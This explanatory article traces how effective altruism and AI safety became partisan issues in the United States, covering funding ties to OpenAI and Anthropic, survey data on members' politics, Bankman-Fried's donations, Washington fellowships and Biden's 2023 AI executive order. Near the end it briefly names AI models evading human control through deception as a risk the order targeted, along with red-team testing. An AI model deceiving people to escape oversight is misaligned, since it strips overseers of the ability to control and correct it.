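# Effective altruism, AI safety and party politics in the United States since 2024

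## What effective altruism and AI safety are, and who makes federal AI policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009. Its members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from very capable systems. Effective altruists have funded and staffed much of this work, though many people who do it are not effective altruists. Since 2024, both have become a matter of party politics in the United States. By September 2026, the Department of Defense was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

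### From charity to AI

Effective altruism started with giving to the poor. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. During the 2010s the idea spread through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its followers mostly gave to causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

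Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important a problem is, how tractable it is (whether more effort would help) and how neglected it is. In the mid-2010s, AI catastrophe looked extremely neglected because very few people worked on it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) says that AI safety would probably not exist in its current form if the cause had not met these criteria.

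The case for AI safety's importance often rests on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They compare projects by the number of lives each can be expected to save. In a hypothetical example, if a trillion people could live in the future, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation, 100 times as many as a malaria program certain to save 10,000.

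If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same project would save an expected 8,000 lives, slightly fewer than the malaria program. But if it reduced the risk by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000. So a person can put AI first without being a longtermist if they think the danger is large and close and that something can be done about it. Much of the disagreement inside the movement is about those factual questions. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" as the shorthand for the hypotheses that he and his colleagues at an EA-linked funder set out to investigate.

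Some critics reject the calculation itself. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that nobody has observed how often advanced AI destroys a civilization. The probabilities come from experts' personal judgment, and they argue that writing them as numbers makes guesses look like measurements. If the calculation counts a nearly infinite number of future people, even a 1% chance of catastrophe outweighs anything that affects only the present, including violations of human rights, which they think nobody should trade off at all. They add that the method favors dangers that are easy to model. Longtermists, they say, pay much less attention to the possibility that rights abuses could erode democracy and leave a society unable to coordinate to stop a later catastrophe.

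The objection about huge numbers works well against anyone who would act on a one-in-a-billion chance. It is weaker against people who believe the chance of disaster within their lifetimes is several percent or more, as many in AI safety do. They may be wrong, but their mistake would be about AI, not about how to weigh tiny probabilities, and a risk can be large even if people decline to estimate it. An effective altruist could accept the point about democratic erosion and include it in the calculation.

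In practice, the movement has not decided everything by calculation. Coefficient Giving, its largest funder of AI safety, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI, global health, animals and the EA community, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which picks charities that help the global poor, to $1 billion.

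### Effective altruists, safety advocates and company staff

Effective altruists, AI safety people and the employees of AI companies are different groups, though politicians and journalists often treat them as one. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, an EA-connected charity that pays for research on the welfare of wild animals, and his job has nothing to do with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, came to the subject through decades of research on neural networks rather than through effective altruism.

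Most employees of AI companies seem to belong to neither the EA nor the AI safety community. Transformer found that nearly 30 people from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, but a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff, which reached 5,300 by November. Conference registrations are a crude measure, since many people share a movement's ideas without attending its events, but they suggest that Anthropic is unusual among AI companies and that most of its staff are not active in EA.

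Some people are involved in both effective altruism and AI safety. Carlsmith, for example, started working at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2019 and wrote about AI risk there. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

People outside the movement also worry about catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

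People who worry about the dangers of AI do not all have the same interests. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), attacked the company in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* for failing to act on its leaders' stated beliefs. He argued that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of denying her organization money to serve Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives.

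Hostile writers tend to count more people as effective altruists. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, divides Anthropic's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. Employees seem to have no way to show that they are not in the second group.

### The links to OpenAI and Anthropic

Still, the institutional ties are real, and the people involved have disclosed some of them. Open Philanthropy developed as the giving arm of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms set out in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the funder got no equity, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared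 oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence. It wrote that its case for the grant depended more on the partnership with OpenAI than on what OpenAI would do with the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI could matter far more than groups that only studied risk, and it was willing to spend heavily on "a relatively small chance of very large impact". Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant from the same year of $3.75 million over three years to the AI safety institute that Soares then ran, an eighth of the OpenAI sum.

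The same document on OpenAI discloses that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties do not make OpenAI an EA organization. Open Philanthropy noted that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible and expected more disagreements.

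In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, where the links are thicker:

- Moskovitz was an early investor. So was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX later damaged the movement's name. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.
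- One co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 under the title "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge.
- Karnofsky, by now Daniela Amodei's husband, joined the company in January 2025 to work on safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 share offering. The promise is voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

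Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has ever identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Many effective altruists found this evasive, given whom she had married and how Anthropic had started. She has since compared herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some ways but has no affiliation, which fits the record better. It also fits a story told by Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. When he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good.

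Anthropic's formal structure has become harder to identify with EA. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members who have no financial stake in the company and gain the power over time to choose a majority of its board. In 2025 the trustees included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and two people with ties to GiveWell. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined the Trust in 2026.

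### Who makes federal AI policy

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Presidents have instead made policy through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. An order needs no vote, but it cannot give an agency powers or money that Congress has withheld, and the next president can cancel it immediately. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A few White House advisers therefore have great influence over federal AI policy, and a group they dislike can quickly lose its influence there.

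The Commerce Department does much of the routine work. One of its bureaus licenses exports of advanced chips. Another part, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the office that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set up that office as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and since June 2025 it has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began as a testing and standards body with no power to license or block models.

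The Pentagon makes policy by buying things. It can write conditions into its contracts or refuse a supplier, and both can move a company faster than a regulation would. Booth, in *Behind my first TIME cover*, recounts how a contract dispute with Anthropic ended with the department declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before put on an American firm. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

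Lasting rules have to come from Congress, where most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a final vote. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so even a united party needed seven more votes. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for taxes and spending, is exempt from the 60-vote rule, so legislators try to include unrelated policies in reconciliation bills. They also attach measures to the annual defense bill because Congress reliably passes it.

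Because of the Senate's 60-vote rule, advocates who want safety requirements need votes from both parties. So do companies that want pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. A reputation for belonging to one party therefore hurts anyone who wants the Senate to pass a bill.

### Four senses of political alignment

People who say that effective altruism or AI safety is aligned with the Democrats could be making any of four claims. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. Anthropic, for example, looks different under each.

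Surveys find that effective altruists lean left, but individuals' beliefs and votes don't establish how a company or foundation that includes them behaves. The surveys are even weaker evidence about AI safety researchers who never joined the movement.

Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that by March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety regulation. Anthropic's employees had separately given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, all Democrats. A donor who cares about a single issue will give to whoever champions it, so a one-sided list of recipients can reflect who sponsored bills on that issue as much as which party the donor prefers.

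Companies and researchers work with the government by advising it, testing models for it, selling to it and taking jobs in it, including under presidents they did not support. In an October 2025 statement, Dario Amodei cited a good conversation with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania and an advisory council that included senior officials from Trump's first term. He was defending Anthropic and chose his examples accordingly, but Booth also describes Anthropic as the AI company most deeply embedded in the military before the contract dispute.

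A group's reputation is how opponents, allies and the press describe it, accurately or not. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House "AI czar", speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organizations that push for tougher regulation. Anthropic has listed "political backlash" over its stance on safety among the risks to its business, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. An official who believes such a description of Anthropic can cancel a contract with the company or stop returning its calls, even though its chief executive has never called himself an effective altruist.

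## How the members of these communities lean politically

Most effective altruists place themselves on the left. The main evidence is the EA Survey, a questionnaire for members that began in 2014 and is now run by the research organization Rethink Priorities. In the 2024 edition, 70% of respondents described themselves as left or center-left, 11.9% as centrist, 7.3% as libertarian and 4.5% as center-right or right. Researchers know much less about the politics of people who work on AI safety, but the limited evidence suggests that this group leans left less strongly.

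### The EA Survey

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 self-selected respondents. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited anyone who identified with the movement or was "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely". They opened the survey in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election. In the 2022 survey, about half of respondents came through the EA Forum or the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so Rethink Priorities can't weight the answers to match the membership, as pollsters do with the census. It suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

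Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that only 34.4% of respondents, roughly 700 people, lived in the United States. Another 13.5% lived in the United Kingdom and 32% elsewhere in Europe. The survey asks about political orientation rather than party or vote, and "left" means something different in the Netherlands, where voters often choose among ten or more parties. Still, the foreign respondents don't seem to cause the leftward skew. In the 2022 survey, 77% of the Americans leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, almost the same as among all respondents.

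YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* provides a national comparison. YouGov asked 3,288 adult citizens a similar question in November and December 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the population.

| | Effective altruists, 2022 | Effective altruists, 2024 | US adults | US adults under 30 | US Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or center-left | 77% | 70% | 26% | 28% | 61% |
| Center | 8% | 12% | 24% | 28% | 21% |
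| Right or center-right | 3% | 4.5% | 34% | 21% | 9% |
| Libertarian | 6% | 7% | not offered | not offered | not offered |
| Other or not sure | 7% | 6% | 15% | 22% | 9% |

Effective altruists are about 2.7 times as likely as American adults to put themselves on the left, and between a seventh and an eighth as likely to put themselves on the right. Leaving out the Americans who weren't sure makes the country about 31% left and 40% right, which narrows the first gap and widens the second. The missing libertarian option also matters a little, but even if every libertarian in the EA Survey were counted on the right, the right would make up only 12% of the movement, about a third of its share of the country.

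Of the groups in the table, Democrats are the closest match to effective altruists. Excluding those who were unsure, 67% of Democrats call themselves left or center-left, nearly the same share as among effective altruists, but the share on the right is about twice as large among Democrats.

### The move toward the center

Between 2022 and 2024, the left-leaning share of respondents fell from 77% to 70%. Almost all of the change came from those who answered "left", whose share fell by about 29%, while center-left and centrist answers became more common. The number of respondents also fell by about 42%, from 3,567 to 2,078, so a possible explanation is that leftists quit in disgust after the collapse of FTX and the movement's other scandals.

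Rethink Priorities tested this by tracking the people it could identify in both surveys. Of the 228 who called themselves left in 2022, 154 did so again and 61 moved to center-left. Of the 292 who were center-left, 32 moved to the center and only seven moved left. Leftists were only slightly more likely than centrists to drop out of the data (77% against 74%), so most of the change seems to come from people describing themselves differently. Some of it may also be noise, because the left-leaning share in 2022 was unusually high compared with the previous three surveys.

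People on the right were slightly less likely to reappear in the 2024 survey. Of the 79 respondents who had been right or center-right in 2022, Rethink Priorities couldn't find 67 (85%) in 2024. The rate for everyone from left to center was 75%, which would have meant losing 59 of the 79. The evidence that conservatives leave more often therefore rests on about eight people, some of whom may have given a different email address. The right's share of respondents rose between the two surveys, so newcomers must have replaced most of those who were missing.

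### AI safety researchers

In April 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own AI alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results. At the same time, the company surveyed about 250 effective altruists, excluding anyone who did technical alignment work.

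About 55% of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. AE Studio found almost no conservatives in either group, only four researchers and two effective altruists. On a standard questionnaire about moral values, both groups put little weight on tradition and a lot on compassion, though the effective altruists scored higher on compassion. The researchers leaned toward individual liberty, while the effective altruists leaned away from it.

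This evidence is thin. Even a random sample of 125 people would have a margin of error of about nine points, and this one was not random. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone by posting on two online forums, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One participant, who had heard about the survey through a training program called AI Safety Camp, doubted that he counted as an alignment researcher. He found in the public data that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio replied that only seven respondents had mentioned the camp and that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work. But if the answers about a pause depend that much on who counts as a researcher, the answers about politics might too.

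The survey also left out the policy advocates who deal with Congress and the White House, whose politics matter most for the field's reputation in Washington. There seems to be no larger or more recent survey of the field's politics, and no survey of its advocates.

Neighboring groups offer some indirect evidence. Much early discussion of AI risk took place among the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. Of 258 people who gave a political label in the 2024 census of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, 36% chose liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat and 5% conservative. Libertarians were almost four times as common there as in the EA Survey. Readers of the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten were 65% Democratic and 10% Republican in early 2025, when Americans as a whole were 28% Democratic and 26% Republican, according to *The General Social Survey and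 the ACX Survey*. The paper includes a warning that the comparison relied heavily on AI-written code. Only 43% of the blog's readers were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, so they are a poor stand-in for people who work on preventing it.

The researchers and the effective altruists still differ enough to make the EA Survey a bad guide to the AI safety field. Most of the effective altruists in AE Studio's sample weren't primarily concerned with AI. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, and only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

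### Why so few conservatives

The easiest explanation is recruitment. The movement developed in universities, and its members' median age was 31 in 2024. Among respondents who named a university, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and nearly 30% one in the top 25. Conservatives are also less likely to come across the movement. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* found that 7.2% of Democrats and 4.3% of Republicans had heard of it. On a stricter test of knowledge, about half as many Republicans as Democrats knew of it.

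These differences are too small to account for the skew. Among adults under 30, YouGov found 28% on the left and 21% on the right. Americans with postgraduate degrees are about 36% liberal and 27% conservative. Left-leaning people hear about the movement twice as often, but even if we double the left's share of either group to reflect that, we get fewer than three left-leaning members for every right-leaning one. The 2024 survey had about 16. Elite universities probably lean further left than other universities, but they would have to lean very far left to close that gap. Big cities don't explain much of it either, since most respondents live outside the movement's main hubs.

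The causes themselves probably explain more of the leftward lean. Effective altruists ask people to give to strangers abroad, and often to care about animals as well; a quarter of the survey's respondents are vegan and another fifth are vegetarian. Someone who thinks charity should start with family, church and country will find much of this unappealing. Psychologists who tested 534 Americans found that liberals scored higher on willingness to sacrifice for distant strangers, other species and future people (a correlation of 0.33) and on choosing whatever option does the most good (0.16). Both correlations are modest. On a scale from 1 (very conservative) to 5 (very liberal), the whole sample averaged 3.4, and the people who scored high on both traits averaged 3.8. Values like these would therefore push the movement to the left, but many conservatives could still share them.

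AI risk should attract people with a wider range of political views than foreign aid does, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people's own families and neighbors. That would fit AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers are less progressive than other effective altruists. But programmers and mathematicians might differ politically from charity workers for other reasons.

A political skew can also perpetuate itself, because people tend to stay where they find others like themselves, and a conservative at an EA conference will find very few. One center-right member has argued that if the imbalance were by race or sex, many people would treat it as evidence of discrimination and want it fixed. The surveys can't show whether he is right, because they cover people who joined but not those who attended once and decided against joining.

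### What "left" means here

Some members think the label "left" is misleading. One argued on the EA Forum that the surveys reflect a skew toward educated urban professionals, who call themselves left to show that they belong. On this view, their ideology is really technocratic liberalism, the belief that experts can improve society through markets and well-designed policy. Its natural allies would be centrist Democrats, British Liberal Democrats and the moderate Republicans of Nelson Rockefeller's day.

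Effective altruists' priorities offer some evidence that they differ from ordinary progressives. In a 2024 poll by Rethink Priorities, Democrats gave climate change an average importance of 8.7 out of 10, nearly as high as cancer research, while Republicans gave it 5.8. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) shows that effective altruists rank climate change near the bottom of their list, though they disagree about it. Over a third put it near the top, and about as many thought it should get little or no funding. The second group's view need not reflect doubts about climate science, because the movement favors neglected problems and many people already work on climate change. But an ordinary progressive organization would have trouble telling its supporters that climate change should get little or none of its money.

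The argument that most members are really centrist technocrats doesn't easily explain why 37% of the 2022 respondents picked "left" when "center-left" was on offer. The later drift toward center-left fits the argument better. Testing it properly would require asking members about issues such as taxes, policing and immigration. *EA politics mini survey results* reports an attempt to do that for American politics, but the survey had 17 respondents, including the person running it.

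Many on the left don't regard effective altruists as allies. Socialist critics object that the movement asks the rich to give their money away but seldom asks how they got it. AlgorithmWatch complains that calculations about future people can override human rights in the present. Conservatives rarely make either criticism. The hostility has also mattered in elections. When effective altruists backed Carrick Flynn for Congress in 2022, critics tied him to "billionaires and techbros", as a commenter recalls in *Has EA given up on politics*.

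### Members' views and the field's reputation

Opponents can easily call the movement left-wing, and members' descriptions of their own politics support the label. With hardly any Republicans, the movement also has few people who can vouch for it in a Republican office or notice that an argument sounds partisan before a senator's staff hears it. AE Studio warned in 2024 that the lack of conservatives could cause problems as both communities did more policy advocacy.

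The timing is wrong for members' views to be the main cause of the field's partisan reputation. The movement leaned left in 2019 nearly as much as in 2022, then moved slightly toward the center before the Trump administration made it an enemy. Ordinary voters also can't have formed the reputation by getting to know members, since Rethink Priorities estimated in 2025 that only 1–2% of American adults really knew what effective altruism was. Politicians and their advisers could judge the movement by more visible things, such as Dustin Moskovitz's repeated gifts to Democrats and the jobs that people from the movement took in Washington.

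## 2020 to 2023: campaign money, Washington staff and the Biden administration

Between 2020 and 2022, effective altruism's biggest funders gave openly to Democrats and hardly at all to Republicans. In 2023, the Biden administration adopted several ideas that AI safety advocates had promoted. Little of the campaign money was related to AI, and the people who worked on AI policy took jobs with both parties. But by the end of 2023, critics were describing the donors and the staff as a single network.

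### Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna became major Democratic donors before AI was a partisan issue. In September 2016 they pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton defeat Donald Trump and to support other Democrats. In the 2020 election cycle they gave roughly $50 million, much of it to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Joe Biden. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Moskovitz and Tuna made these gifts personally, separately from Open Philanthropy's grants, and opposition to Trump explains the gifts better than any view about AI.

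Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supported the same super PAC through his trading firm, Alameda Research, which gave it $5.2 million in 2020, according to Blockworks. The Washington Times (2022) put the total for Biden at over $11 million, counting everyone associated with Alameda and FTX. In the 2022 cycle, only George Soros gave more to Democrats than Bankman-Fried did (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022). His disclosed gifts were nearly $40 million for Democrats and $262,200, under 1% of the total, for Republicans, according to Fox Business' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was also prolific donor to Republicans*.

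After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried said he had given about the same amount to each party and was the Republicans' third-biggest donor that year (Mendoza 2022, *SBF says he secretly donated to Republicans as much as Democrats*). He said he had kept the Republican gifts secret because liberal reporters would have been furious. Such gifts usually pass through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so nobody can check the total from public records. He also had an obvious reason, at that point, to want allies in both parties.

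In February 2023 prosecutors backed up part of the story, alleging that Bankman-Fried and his associates had made more than 300 illegal contributions, some of them through colleagues who gave his money under their own names. According to the indictment, as described by Fortune (2023), a consultant told one colleague that he would be "the center-left face of our spending", while another "publicly aligned himself with conservatives". The two were probably Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, both FTX executives. Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried gave through others because he didn't want either partisan label, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). Salame pleaded guilty to campaign finance violations and another offense and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison, Fortune (2024) reported. Prosecutors dropped the campaign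 finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas hadn't agreed to extradite him on it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

Most of the known money went to the Democratic side, even with the colleagues' gifts included. CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, counted more than $80 million in political gifts from former FTX executives in 2022, with 63% going to liberal groups and the remaining $30 million or so going elsewhere. If all of this was Bankman-Fried's money and he split his giving evenly between the parties, he must have secretly given Republicans at least another $20 million.

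Much of Bankman-Fried's giving served his business. Roll Call reported that the indictment listed legislation favorable to FTX among his aims. But he also cared who won the presidency. In May 2022 he said he might spend between $100 million and $1 billion on the 2024 election, depending on whether Trump ran, according to the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch.

### Carrick Flynn's primary

In January 2022 Bankman-Fried launched a super PAC called Protect Our Future and provided $27 million of the $28 million it raised. Its stated purpose was to elect lawmakers who would plan for the long term, especially for pandemics. Modern Consensus reported that it supported Democrats such as Lucy McBath in Georgia and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. It spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new Sixth District.

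Flynn had done policy research at institutes with EA ties, and he campaigned mainly on preventing the next pandemic. Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million on his race, and effective altruists donated and volunteered. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, normally stayed out of contested primaries but spent about $1 million supporting Flynn. His rivals jointly protested its involvement. Bankman-Fried gave the group $6 million during the same election cycle. In May, Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with 18%, or about 13,000 votes, so Protect Our Future spent more than $750 for each vote he received.

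The race did little to make effective altruists part of the Democratic establishment. They had spent money trying to elect a newcomer to a seat that local Democrats wanted for one of their own, and he lost. But critics could still cite the race as evidence of partisanship, because the movement's first big electoral project was an attempt to send a Democrat to Congress. Salame funded a separate super PAC for Republicans, but few people associated it with effective altruism.

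### What FTX's collapse did

Bankman-Fried had been the movement's standard-bearer, as Scribner put it, and his philanthropy was one of its largest sources of new money. FTX's Future Fund, which began making grants in early 2022, paid for AI safety research, pandemic work and community building. Its staff resigned within days of FTX's collapse. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay by a longtime critic of the movement, described "a gaping hole in the budget and brand of EA". It appeared in a section of Vox that had received a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

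Sam Bankman-Fried damaged the movement's credibility partly because he had said he earned money in order to give it away, and effective altruists had held him up as proof that this worked. Critics could now argue that people who calculate the greatest good will excuse fraud in pursuit of it. They could at least argue that the movement's leaders had missed an enormous risk close to them while claiming expertise about risks to civilization, a charge that is harder to answer. In a survey that Rethink Priorities ran after FTX collapsed, nearly a third of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership.

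Association with Bankman-Fried became embarrassing for both parties in Washington. Politicians gave his contributions to charity, and the managers of FTX's bankruptcy asked them to pay the money back. But the scandal didn't keep AI safety advocates out of government, and the field gained most of its influence in 2023, when effective altruism's reputation was at its worst. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and lawmakers who had never thought about the dangers of AI now wanted advice.

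### How advocates came to work in Washington

Advocates had prepared for this by paying for staff and research. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was the main route into government offices. It began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it another $11.8 million in 2023. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon recruits people with expertise in AI or biotechnology, trains them in policy and helps place them for one or two years in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The host doesn't have to pay their salaries. Many fellows then receive permanent job offers, so a temporary grant can have effects for years.

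Open Philanthropy also supported research institutes that advise the government, above all RAND, a large nonprofit that has worked for the Pentagon and other agencies since the 1940s. Jason Matheny took over RAND in July 2022, after leading White House policy on technology and national security, according to RAND's official biography, *Jason Matheny* (2023). He had earlier founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to which Open Philanthropy gave $100 million. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it for a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a fund for research on emerging technology. An earlier grant, in April, brought the year's total to about $16 million. That was a small share of RAND's annual budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, but a lot for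 AI policy research.

Politico made this network widely known in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had chosen the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation with him, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that were writing AI rules.

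The people Politico quoted mostly objected to the influence of money, not to a party. They feared that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from restraining technology companies now. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licensing would protect the few companies that could comply, including those connected to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake.

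Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that the funder had any say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, he said Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, until they could set up their own legal entity. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets the fellows' hosts direct their work. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

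These replies refute the idea that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows orders, but they don't show that it lacked influence. A funder that thinks AI is dangerous can change policy just by helping more people who understand AI work in government, especially when Congress has so few of its own. The arrangement was legal, and Horizon publicly announced its fellows. It is still fair to ask, as it would be if an oil company had funded them, whether the public deserved clearer notice of who paid them.

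### RAND and the network

Politico's second investigation, published in December 2023, reported that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order on AI. It described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in Biden's White House. Matheny had told a RAND meeting in October that the organization's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week. The investigation appeared a month after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* noted that all the board members from outside the company had EA connections.

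RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that the organization exists to research important subjects and share its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND said its contribution was initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, and later said that Matheny had no role in drafting it. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center on biological and technological risks, complained to VentureBeat about Politico's "conspiratorial tone". He said effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them.

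Scholars more critical of the movement give a similar account of how this happened. Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A typical recruit might join a student group, read the forums, choose a career on the community's advice and take a job at an AI company, while still reading and discussing papers within the same circle. Members carried the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. When officials on both sides of the Atlantic began to worry about existential risk, they turned to this community for solutions.

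Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture before they can evaluate its claims, because it joins moral conviction and technical research so closely. Their worry is reasonable, since people who train together, fund one another and cite one another can mistake agreement within the group for independent confirmation. But their study explains how the community reached policymakers and doesn't assess whether its advice was wrong. A small field that was right about a neglected danger would probably also be this close-knit.

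### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined this as a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception. AI safety researchers considered deception of this kind a central concern, but few other people took it seriously at the time.

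Companies had to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done about them.

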